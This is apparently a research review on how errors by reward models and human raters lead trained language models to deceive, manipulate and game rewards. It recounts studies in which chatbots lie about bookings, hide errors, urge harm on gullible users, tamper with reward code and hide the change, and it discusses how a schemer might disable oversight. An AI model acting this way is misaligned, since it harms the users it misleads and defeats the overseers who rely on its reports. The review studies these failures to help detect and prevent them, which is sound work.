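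Kwa and his co-authors proved that when errors have light tails and are unrelated to true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit, as long as true value itself has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed, although one case was ambiguous. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible string, though, and their proof that heavy-tailed errors allow bad policies doesn't show that training would find those policies. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by setting upper and lower limits on the score.

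Light tails alone don't make a score safe. Gao and his co-authors saw true reward fall, and Kwa and his co-authors think reward models like Gao's probably have light tails. Kwa and his co-authors attribute the fall to errors that depend on the answer's true value. In their example, true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right except for answers with true values between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with standard deviation 2. The average error is zero at every true value, but an answer that scores above 6 is about a million times more likely to be a mediocre answer with a lucky error than an answer truly worth more than 6. However strictly the developer selects for high scores, the average true value of the selected answers levels off at no more than 1.

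### Errors on a few prompts

Selective deception needs only a few prompts on which raters are predictably wrong. The penalised objective shows what a drift limit does here, because the best policy can be worked out separately for each prompt. The penalty is strict or lenient in the same way on every prompt, so if a misleading answer scores $G$ more than the honest one, then

$$\text{odds of misleading after training}=\text{odds at the start}\times e^{G/\tau}$$

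This formula does not depend on the share of prompts on which raters are wrong. If the policy starts with a 1% chance of misleading and $G=1$, a penalty of $\tau=0.1$ lets that chance eventually rise to 99.6% on the affected prompts, whether they are 10% of all prompts or 0.01%. The rise can take longer when the affected prompts are rare, as the earlier calculation of training's push showed.

A stricter penalty of $\tau=0.5$ limits the chance to about 7%, but it holds back good answers just as much. An excellent honest answer that starts at 1% and scores one point more than the alternative also reaches only about 7%.

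A cap on average drift is even weaker. Raising the chance of a misleading answer from 1% to 100% adds 4.6 nats of drift on each affected prompt. If 1% of prompts are affected, the average rises by only 0.046 nats, which a developer who allows as much drift as best-of-16 sampling would hardly notice.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies deception using a model in which the policy sees everything that happens, but the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. The rater prefers whichever outcome seems better on that guess, so training raises the policy's apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than its true value, $J$.

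The gap between the two comes from overestimation, $E^+$, and underestimation, $E^-$, each averaged over everything the policy does:

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-$$

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher apparent value. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower true value, meaning that it gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less.

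Lang et al. proved that whenever training prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the preferred policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower, so apparent value minus true value is larger. That requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

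Their main example is an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the rater minds it slightly more than a visible one. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure.

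If CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks that the two explanations of a silent log are equally likely, the policies compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | −2 | 1 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and discards error messages | 4.5 | 3 |

Training chooses the policy that hides errors because the rater scores a silent log higher (−2) than a visible failure (−4), even while believing that half of silent logs hide a failure. Training favors honest logging only if the rater believes that more than five in six silent logs hide a failure. In general, if the rater scores a hidden failure $r$ points lower than a visible one, the threshold is $5/(5+r)$, so a rater who scores them the same would have to be certain that a silent log hides a failure.

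More suspicion can instead lead to overjustification, where the assistant accepts a worse expected outcome to avoid looking dishonest. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater values at −4.4, so training favors attempting the installation with full logging, which is worth −2.5.

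Lang and colleagues then tried giving the training algorithm the rater's beliefs on seeing each log. In four test cases with simulated raters, this produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those results to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without the instruction that discards errors, so no amount of feedback could establish how much the rater valued each kind of installation.

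These are toy problems with an idealised rater, who weighs up every possible explanation and makes only random slips. Deceptive inflation counts as deception in the sense used here, unlike the errors in the other studies, because the assistant has the information to know that the rater's belief is false. The definition doesn't require the policy to intend anything, however. If answers are either right or wrong and score 1 or 0, the average overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, which connects this theory to the false positive rate.

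### Coverage, drift and observation

Developers can improve coverage by collecting fresh ratings as the policy changes and by checking its highest-scoring outputs against ground truth. In the five-answer example, ten answers drawn at random at the start have about a 10% chance of including the false one, while ten that each won a best-of-64 selection are almost certain to include it. Gao and his co-authors estimated that replacing the reward model $k$ times during training would add $\beta d\log k$ to true reward, assuming for simplicity that each new reward model is as good as the last. The new ratings help only if the raters can recognise the false answer.

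Limits on drift should depend on how much data the reward model learned from, and bounding the score protects against heavy tails. Developers should also look at drift on each prompt, because a large change on a few prompts barely affects the average. They can use drift to choose which answers to examine, but not to determine whether a change is deceptive.

Neither measure helps when raters can observe only part of what happened. The theorem about deceptive inflation already assumes unlimited comparisons, so more ratings of the same log would not help. Raters need to see more of what happened. Where full observation is too expensive to provide every time, Lang and co-authors suggest mixing a few fully informed ratings with many cheaper ones, or letting raters question the policy, though this depends on the policy answering truthfully. In the CUDA example, a rater who could read the commands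 as well as the log would see the instruction that discards errors.

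## Whether models learn to exploit rare errors

A policy that can predict even a few of its raters' mistakes scores higher by deceiving selectively than by being honest, but training does not always find the highest-scoring policy. To test whether it does, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users and varied the share of users who rewarded harmful answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2025).

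### Learning which users to mislead

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The team repeated the basic experiment on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A separate language model played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up clicks and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They repeated this with fresh conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

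In the first experiments, every user gave exploitable feedback. Users of a therapy chatbot liked being told to go ahead with whatever was tempting them. Users of a booking assistant disliked hearing that a booking had failed, and they couldn't see the error message that the assistant received. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging a chef who had once overdosed to take a little heroin before a critic's visit, and the booking assistant was telling users it had made reservations when it hadn't.

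Before training, the chatbot gave almost no harmful answers in most of these settings, and the training method explores only by random sampling, so the researchers were surprised that it found the harmful answers. They suspect it picked up on subtle differences among the harmless ones. If so, the earlier calculation of how often a policy produces a successful lie by chance understates the risk. When a slightly flattering answer scores slightly better than a neutral one, a policy can reach a serious lie in small steps, each of which it already takes often enough for training to reinforce.

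Next, the researchers made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only a minority, whom they call gameable, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harm. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user. When just 2% of users were gameable, it still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. For example, a restaurant owner called Mateo writes that he shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. If his profile describes him as willing to explore the causes of his anger, the chatbot offers to help him do that. If it describes him as believing that the chatbot's advice is infallible, the chatbot tells him that his staff and family are weak and that he should shout at them more.

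This is the best direct evidence that rare errors can teach a policy to behave badly only where that pays. It has several limits:

- The 2% of users may have made up much more than 2% of the training data. Only the best- and worst-rated sixteenths counted, so if every gameable user's conversation had been among the best-rated, those users would have supplied about a third of the positive examples.
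- The profiles almost announced which users were gameable. The researchers had instructed the model that wrote them to imply that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot.
- Gameable users reliably rewarded harmful encouragement. Real people are less consistent.
- The experiment with 2% tested harmful encouragement, which is closer to manipulation than to deception. The booking assistant learned to lie in a setting where every user could be fooled.

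An error rate of 2% is also far higher than one in ten thousand, and the experiment doesn't show at what rate between the two the effect would disappear.

### When the cues are weaker

The researchers worried that the word "gullible" made gameable users too easy to identify, so they tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version, the only difference between the two groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profiles described gullible people. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful.

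They also removed the profiles. When the two groups' opening messages differed fairly clearly, the chatbot again learned quickly. When the differences were subtle, it struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but did better after seeing a reply. When the opening messages did not differ, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and often misjudged the user. In these last two versions, about 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with about 20% of those with other users.

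That behaviour pays when half the users are gameable, because about 79% of the harmful conversations are with people who reward them. If only 2% were gameable, the share would be

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.75}{0.02\times 0.75+0.98\times 0.20}\approx 7\%$$

Harmful answers would then raise the average score only if a success gained more than 13 times what a failure lost. The researchers make the same point without the arithmetic, noting that a policy unsure who it is talking to has to account for how common gameable users are. Exploiting rare errors therefore requires much clearer cues than exploiting common ones. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to make it more likely than not that a user is gameable, whereas if 50% are, any cue that is more common among gameable users is enough.

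Paid raters give a policy fewer cues, because it usually has no information about the individual who will score its answer. It can then exploit only the mistakes that raters share. When raters hold the conversations themselves, though, what they write reveals something about them. Even when raters don't write the prompts, the subject of a prompt can be a good enough cue, as in the Great Wall example.

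### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets, but it improved the therapy chatbot's results on public benchmarks. Its score on one sycophancy test fell from 0.14 before any training on user feedback to 0.06, and its toxicity score fell from 0.12 to 0.04. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13 and 0.10, almost the same as before. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks would have concluded that the first chatbot had become safer and the second had not changed.

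The other remedy is closer to accurate reinforcement. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These often helped, but none was clearly the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the bad examples did not add up when the two were combined.

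On therapy and politics, GPT-4o-mini's vetoes caught much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to produce it. It had only borderline conversations left to learn from, and it generalized from these to extremes that training had never rewarded. Catching every flagrant case may therefore not be enough if raters consistently score a slightly bad answer above a slightly better one.

On the booking and advice tasks, GPT-4o-mini missed too many bad responses. Its vetoes stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. When its search for a film festival pass failed, it hid the error and remarked that subtitles can be tiring. The researchers had shown GPT-4o-mini the error messages and told it explicitly that hiding errors from the user was deceptive.

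The team also let trained chatbots reason in a private scratchpad. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it was a contorted justification of whatever answer training had rewarded. In Cotra's training game, a model knowingly ignores what raters want, so these chatbots are better evidence that training rewards exploiting users than that it produces a model that understands what it is doing.

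### From flattery to tampering

A model that learns to exploit easy errors might also exploit others that training has never rewarded. Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could get more reward by cheating, and the cheating became more serious as the series went on. At the start, the model could get more reward by agreeing with a user's politics. Later, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. At the end, the researchers gave it access to a version of the code that calculated its reward, but did not train it on that final task.

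The model rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Zero cases in 100,000 trials makes a true rate above about 0.003% unlikely, and at that rate we would expect only about one case in 32,768 trials.

For this experiment, the researchers chose tasks that rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad in which to plan. Anthropic does not claim that its production models of the time would behave this way in realistic situations.

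Training the model to be harmless barely changed how often it tampered, while training away its sycophancy reduced the tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. This suggests that correcting an error after a model has learned to exploit it may be less effective than never rewarding the exploit. Later work has also studied how misbehaviour can spread from reward hacking.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a policy will discover a rare error, because the training tasks were designed to offer opportunities to cheat. But it shows that exploiting common errors can make a policy slightly more likely to attempt something it has never been rewarded for. Even a rate of 0.14% could have provided enough successes for training to reinforce if the final task had been part of a long training run.

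### A model taught its raters' errors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built an approval-seeking model. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong, or marking down answers that tell users to see a doctor. They trained a model on documents that presented these biases as facts. One document was a food blogger's account of an invented Oxford study on the chocolate bias.

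At this stage the model had been trained on text about the biases, but it exploited them about as often as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with examples to imitate and then with reinforcement learning from a simulated reward model that actually had those biases. They removed examples in which the other five could have been exploited, and the simulated reward model gave no reward for exploiting those five.

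For each bias, they measured

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{answers in which the model used the bias}}{\text{answers in which it could have used the bias}}$$

The rate rose for the 47 biases that training had rewarded, as expected, and for the five that it had never rewarded. The model also adopted new biases that it read about in a prompt. When one of several news articles there reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model put an unnecessary code block in its answer to a question about solar panels.

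A policy that had only learned 47 tricks would not have done this. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model had acquired a general aim of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. With such an aim, how readily the policy exploits a rare error no longer depends on how often the error occurs in training. In the earlier calculation, the policy had to try a misleading answer by chance before training could reinforce it. A model with a general aim of pleasing its raters can start exploiting an error as soon as it learns about the error, even after training has ended.

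But the researchers taught the model this aim. They told it about the biases, showed it how to exploit them, and rewarded it for doing so on a wide range of tasks. They also trained it to deny having the aim by including among the 47 biases a supposed bias against answers that admit to being influenced by flaws in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many errors it would take, or how common they would have to be, for a model to acquire such an aim by itself.

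Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. Those three succeeded because they found documents in the training data that described biases. A real developer might not have such documents if a model picked up the aim from many diffuse influences.

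### Students that outgrow their teachers

There is also evidence that models need not learn every error in their training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model as a stand-in for fallible human raters. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured the result by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

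$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels but 72% after training on the weak model's labels. The PGR is then 12/20, or 60%. It would be zero if the strong model did no better than the weak model.

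On language tasks, strong models usually did better than their teachers. With a teacher of roughly GPT-2's ability and a student of GPT-4's, the researchers recovered nearly 80% of the gap by adding a training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers over the labels. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does. On that task, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%.

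Even the better figure is an average over the weak models' many errors, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the student copied a particular mistake that recurs in a recognisable situation. A student could ignore most of its teacher's scattered errors and still copy every recurring one. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model might find human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors. The student also learned from a fixed set of labels, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning generates new answers and gets more reward for any that exploit an error.

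A theoretical result explains which errors a student is likely to drop. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that picks, from a fixed family of possible rules, the one that best matches the teacher's labels. If the true rule is in the family, and any average of two rules in the family is too, then

$$\text{student's error}\leq\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}$$

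The teacher's error, the student's error and the misfit are all average squared differences. The misfit is the difference between the student's answers and the labels it learned from. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.02. If the student can reproduce the labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the formula does not guarantee any improvement over the teacher.

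So the student improves on its teacher because it cannot copy the teacher's mistakes. Random errors are hard to copy because no rule describes them, but a false belief shared by all raters is easy to copy. A more capable student may copy more of these beliefs because it can represent a richer set of rules. The result holds only under its assumptions, but it supports the distinction between random and systematic error.

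In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang and colleagues (2024) later trained strong models on weak models' labels while giving the strong models a conflicting objective. Some of them behaved well in cases the weak model understood and badly in cases it didn't, and the problem tended to get worse as the gap in ability grew.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alignment researcher Alex Turner objects to how people describe the problem, arguing in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it but doesn't automatically make a model want reward. On this view, a policy is a collection of habits that training has reinforced. If the policy never tries a particular trick, the reward that trick would have earned has no effect on it.

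The same objection came up in the discussion of Cotra's post, with neuroscientists as the example. The brain very probably learns by some kind of reinforcement, and some neuroscientists know that directly stimulating certain parts of it would be highly rewarding. Yet they don't wire up their own brains, which illustrates that knowing how to get reward is different from being motivated to get it.

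Cotra replied that she was making a claim about behaviour and took no position on what the model would value. She argued that once a model can work out which action would score highest, doing so raises its score, and training reinforces that way of thinking. The model might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Her critic answered that a model wouldn't start thinking this way unless reward already motivated it.

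Turner and Cotra disagree about whether a model ever tries aiming for reward during training. If it does, even by accident, Turner's mechanism favours Cotra's conclusion, because reward would strengthen the computations that led to the attempt. Cotra makes this argument about security flaws in the *Appendices* to her post on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. She writes that a successful attempt to exploit a flaw would immediately reinforce whatever led the model to try it, and that a later penalty might not be enough to undo that.

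The therapy chatbots fit Turner's account well. They could have learned a habit of encouraging certain users without considering their score, and the habit still did harm. Turner's objection gives developers some reason to worry less about errors so rare that a policy never happens to exploit them, but not about errors it meets repeatedly. The looser standard of accuracy is also most plausible for those rare errors. Marks and colleagues' model shows that training can produce something closer to a general pursuit of reward, though only with a lot of help.

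### Is honesty easier to learn?

Cotra's main reply to the claim that training favours honesty is that deception would earn significantly more reward. She also answers the separate reasons people give for the claim, the first of which is that honesty is simpler. A liar has to keep track of both its real beliefs and its pretended ones, which people find tiring. Cotra replies that people rarely face situations where lying would benefit them greatly, and that when they do, they often lie despite the effort, as undercover agents do when their lives depend on it. She adds that people may find lying difficult because of their evolutionary history, which a model doesn't share.

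The second reason is that a model punished early for crude tricks may keep its aversion to them, just as most children who learn not to steal grow into adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra doubts the comparison for two reasons. Early training could give a model many other tendencies that happened to earn reward at the time, such as curiosity, and she doubts that an aversion to tricks would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. A model has also been trained on a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, including papers about reinforcement learning, so it isn't much like an impressionable child.

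The most general argument for expecting models to be honest draws on the record of machine learning. Theorists might have expected training to get stuck on difficult problems, models to fail outside the data they learned from, and very large models to memorise their data and learn nothing useful. All three turned out better than that, so perhaps honesty will too. Cold Takes gives Cotra's answer that training has been surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward, including in new situations. That is not reassuring when the highest reward goes to something other than what people want.

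These replies all depend on how much of an advantage deception gives. If raters' exploitable errors are very rare, her replies are much weaker, and simplicity or early habits could well determine what the model learns.

Cotra also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has a certain ability, set up training that rewards using it, and correctly predict what specific thing the model will do instead. They would have to do this in many domains. Weak-to-strong generalisation is a partial example, because training rewarded strong models for copying their weak teacher's mistakes and they often didn't. But nobody had first shown that the strong models could predict those mistakes, and on the task most relevant to human feedback they recovered little of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

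### Predicting the rater instead of reporting the truth

Before Cotra's post, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had identified a difficulty with the argument that honesty is simpler. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Because it has learned to predict what the vault's cameras will show, it may know whether the diamond is still there, even if a thief has put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The developers want to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows.

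They train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently. Two very different reporters would do well:

- A direct translator works out what the AI believes and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the camera footage would believe, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer when people are right. When a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Both fit the training data equally well if it includes only cases that people judge correctly, but the human simulator fits better if people have labelled even a few cases wrongly.

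A simplified calculation shows how much better. Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 20 wrong. A perfect human simulator predicts every label. A direct translator can't tell which labels are wrong, so the most it can do is give each of its answers a probability of 99.8%. If its error is measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each label, the total in bits is

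$$10{,}000\times\left[-0.002\log_2 0.002-0.998\log_2 0.998\right]\approx 208$$

If training weighs a bit of simplicity the same as a bit of fit, it favors the direct translator only if that model's description is at least 208 bits shorter. With one wrong label instead of 20, the required difference is about 15 bits. With the original error rate and a million labels, it is about 20,800 bits. The size of the dataset therefore matters as well as the error rate, just as the number of opportunities in a training run does.

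Nobody knows how much more complicated a human simulator would be. It needs a detailed model of people, but a powerful AI that has read a lot of human writing may already have one. Translating an alien representation of the world into human terms might be no simpler. Christiano and his co-authors considered penalising reporters for being complicated or slow, among other ideas, and found a way each could fail.

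This argument bears directly on rare errors, though it is theoretical. The human simulator learns from labels that people have already provided, so the policy doesn't need to plan, care about reward or discover a trick by accident. However, the argument is about which policy fits the data best, and training might settle on one that fits slightly worse, as with the three policies. The experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation found models that did so when the errors were common and hard to predict.

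### Different motives behind the same behaviour

In 2025 Shlegeris and Alex Mallen, his colleague at Redwood Research, proposed a way to think about which motives training would produce, called the behavioural selection model. It asks which patterns of thought would, through the actions they cause in training, do most to get themselves reinforced and carried into the deployed model. One of the two explained it further in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, which gives three main answers:

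| Type | What it aims for | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or being selected by training | It directly pursues what gets it selected |
| Schemer | Some long-term goal of its own | It plays along in order to gain influence later |
| Kludge | A mixture of things that happened to earn reward | Its many aims fit the training tasks closely |

If one way of behaving earns the most reward, the best versions of a schemer, a fitness-seeker and a kludge all behave that way, reward hacking wherever they can. A developer therefore couldn't tell which type it had by watching the model in training. After deployment, a schemer might try to disable oversight. A capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get what it wants, while a kludge would be much less likely to pursue a strategy unlike any it had used before.

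Turner's collection of habits is close to a kludge. Cotra's argument covers kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers because it concerns the behaviour they share, but the differences between them matter more for rare errors. A kludge should exploit only errors that were common enough in training to shape it, or errors that resemble them. A fitness-seeker or a schemer could exploit an error it had never encountered, if it recognised the opportunity. More accurate raters would remove many of the habits that make up a harmful kludge. If the policy is already a fitness-seeker, they would help only where it expects them to be accurate.

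The model's author acknowledges that it leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them, which could be the dominant influence. It also leaves out cultural change among AIs that communicate and remember, which the author expects to matter once they can work coherently for long enough.

Developers can test for some of these differences by telling a model that its raters have a new bias, as Marks and colleagues did with the blocks of code. This should have little effect on a kludge but should change the behaviour of a fitness-seeker that believes the claim. A schemer might also respond, or might recognise the test and ignore the bias. If a model adopts the new bias, the developer needs to worry about more than the errors it found in training.

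## Measuring how often raters are fooled

A developer can estimate how often outputs fool its raters by having them score work whose quality it already knows. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks with known answers, and hide those answers from the raters.
2. Plant flaws and misleading arguments in some of the outputs.
3. Record the share of wrong outputs that the raters accept, as well as their average accuracy.
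4. Sort the errors by whether a policy could predict them from the task or the rater.
5. Train a policy on these raters' scores, then measure the raters again on what it produces.

Most studies so far cover only one or two of these steps.

### Sandwiching

Measuring how often raters are fooled requires tasks that are hard for the raters but whose answers someone else knows. In 2021 Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose knowledge falls between that of the participants and that of a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the work once the participants believe they have succeeded. Her example was medical advice from GPT-3, which was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with plenty of outdated and debunked material. People with no medical training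 would have to get only sound advice from it, without consulting a clinician or a textbook.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could talk to a 52-billion-parameter chatbot but could not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes allowed per question. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it.

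| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Participant with chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of participants with chatbot | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the chatbot together did better than either did alone. But among questions where the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the reading questions.

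Bowman and colleagues list several reasons not to rely on this method for more capable models. They showed participants the right answer after each question, so people could learn which tactics worked, but real overseers wouldn't get this feedback. They also left out one participant per task who had beaten the chatbot unaided. They measured how often participants answered correctly, but didn't report how often participants accepted a false answer from the chatbot.

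*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that participants did worse on questions where they exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot. People may talk longer about harder questions, but the pattern suggests that much of the gain came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the chatbot. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question the rater can.

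The team then ran its own study with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, because few participants would know much about them. Each of 192 people got four two-option questions, and the chatbot's answer was right on exactly three of the four. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

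In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks. They read an answer written by GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. They scored 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to check. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because finding support for any one of its claims made the conclusion seem more likely.

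*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to users who can't fully specify the software they want or reliably check what a model builds.

### Planting flaws

An answer key is enough to measure how often raters are wrong when the output is a single choice. Reports and programs can be mostly right and still contain a serious fault, so researchers deliberately insert faults and count how many the raters find.

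*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tests AI reviewers on ten psychology papers in which Litvak planted 100 errors. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If these systems scored a policy's work in training, the policy's best way to mislead them would be to leave things out. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

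A rater who flags everything will catch every planted flaw, so the test also needs work without flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false accusations by giving AI reviewers clean copies of papers in astrophysics and machine learning. (It calls these false positives, the reverse of the usage here.) Most systems had low false accusation rates overall, but their complaints about mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning, compared with 3% for general complaints. If a developer heavily punished every flagged error, a policy might learn to leave out the mathematics, which would make its work harder to check.

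There is less evidence about human experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

The proportion of wrong outputs in the test matters too. In many oversight experiments, a model argues for the wrong answer half the time, so participants soon learn not to trust it. Recchia's participants knew only that the model was right most of the time, which is closer to what a rater of a good model would expect. Raters who have just seen 50 correct answers may read the next one less carefully than raters who expect half the answers to be wrong.

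### Accepted errors and average accuracy

Suppose raters score 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. A rater who accepts everything is 95% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%. Another rater catches 45 of the 50 wrong outputs but also rejects 76 of the 950 good ones. This rater is only 92% accurate but has a false positive rate of 10%. A policy could get wrong outputs approved much more easily with the first rater, even though that rater is more accurate.

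In Recchia's first study, participants were right 71% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show how much worse they did when the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot's own answer was wrong on 192 questions, one for each participant. Participants were wrong or undecided on 120 of these (62%) and right on the other 72. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants didn't have to catch an error. On the 576 questions where the chatbot's own answer was right, participants were right about 82% of the time.

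The false positive rate has to be compared with the share of good outputs that raters accept. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a misleading answer earns a higher average reward than an honest one whenever raters accept that kind of misleading answer more often than honest answers. For example, a rater who accepts 30% of false answers rewards honesty if they accept 95% of true ones, but rewards deception if they accept only 25%.

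### Which errors a policy could predict

In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), members of the public tried to tell real photographs of legal evidence from AI-generated ones. They accepted 29% of the fake receipts but 43% of the fake pictures of damaged electronics. This error is systematic and depends on the task, since anyone who fakes a picture knows its category.

A developer can look for such patterns by hiding the raters' verdicts on some wrong outputs and trying to predict which of those outputs the raters accepted. The prediction should use everything the policy might know, such as the topic, the wording of the prompt, the kind of flaw, and any information about the rater. If it does better than chance, the errors are at least partly systematic. If it doesn't, the developer has learned less, because a more capable policy might find a pattern the developer missed.

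Giving the same outputs to several raters separates individual mistakes from shared ones, which are easier to exploit. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had students with programming experience judge whether programs were correct. The correlation between two students' verdicts was 0.63, while the correlation between their verdicts and true correctness was only 0.49. If the students had had nothing in common except some ability to recognise correct programs, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about

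$$0.49\times 0.49\approx 0.24$$

Most of the students' agreement must therefore have come from something else. In a pilot study, the team had noticed that students usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. Passing the two simplest tests for a problem correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, and predicted them better than true correctness did. High agreement among raters can therefore be a warning sign if they are all relying on the same shortcut.

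### Training against the raters

The measurements so far use outputs that nobody has optimised to please raters. Wen and colleagues also carried out the fifth step. They trained one small language model to answer questions about QuALITY stories and another to write programs, and compared raters' judgements before and after reinforcement learning.

The question-answering policy chose between two options and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. They rewarded the programming policy if its program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the students' habit.

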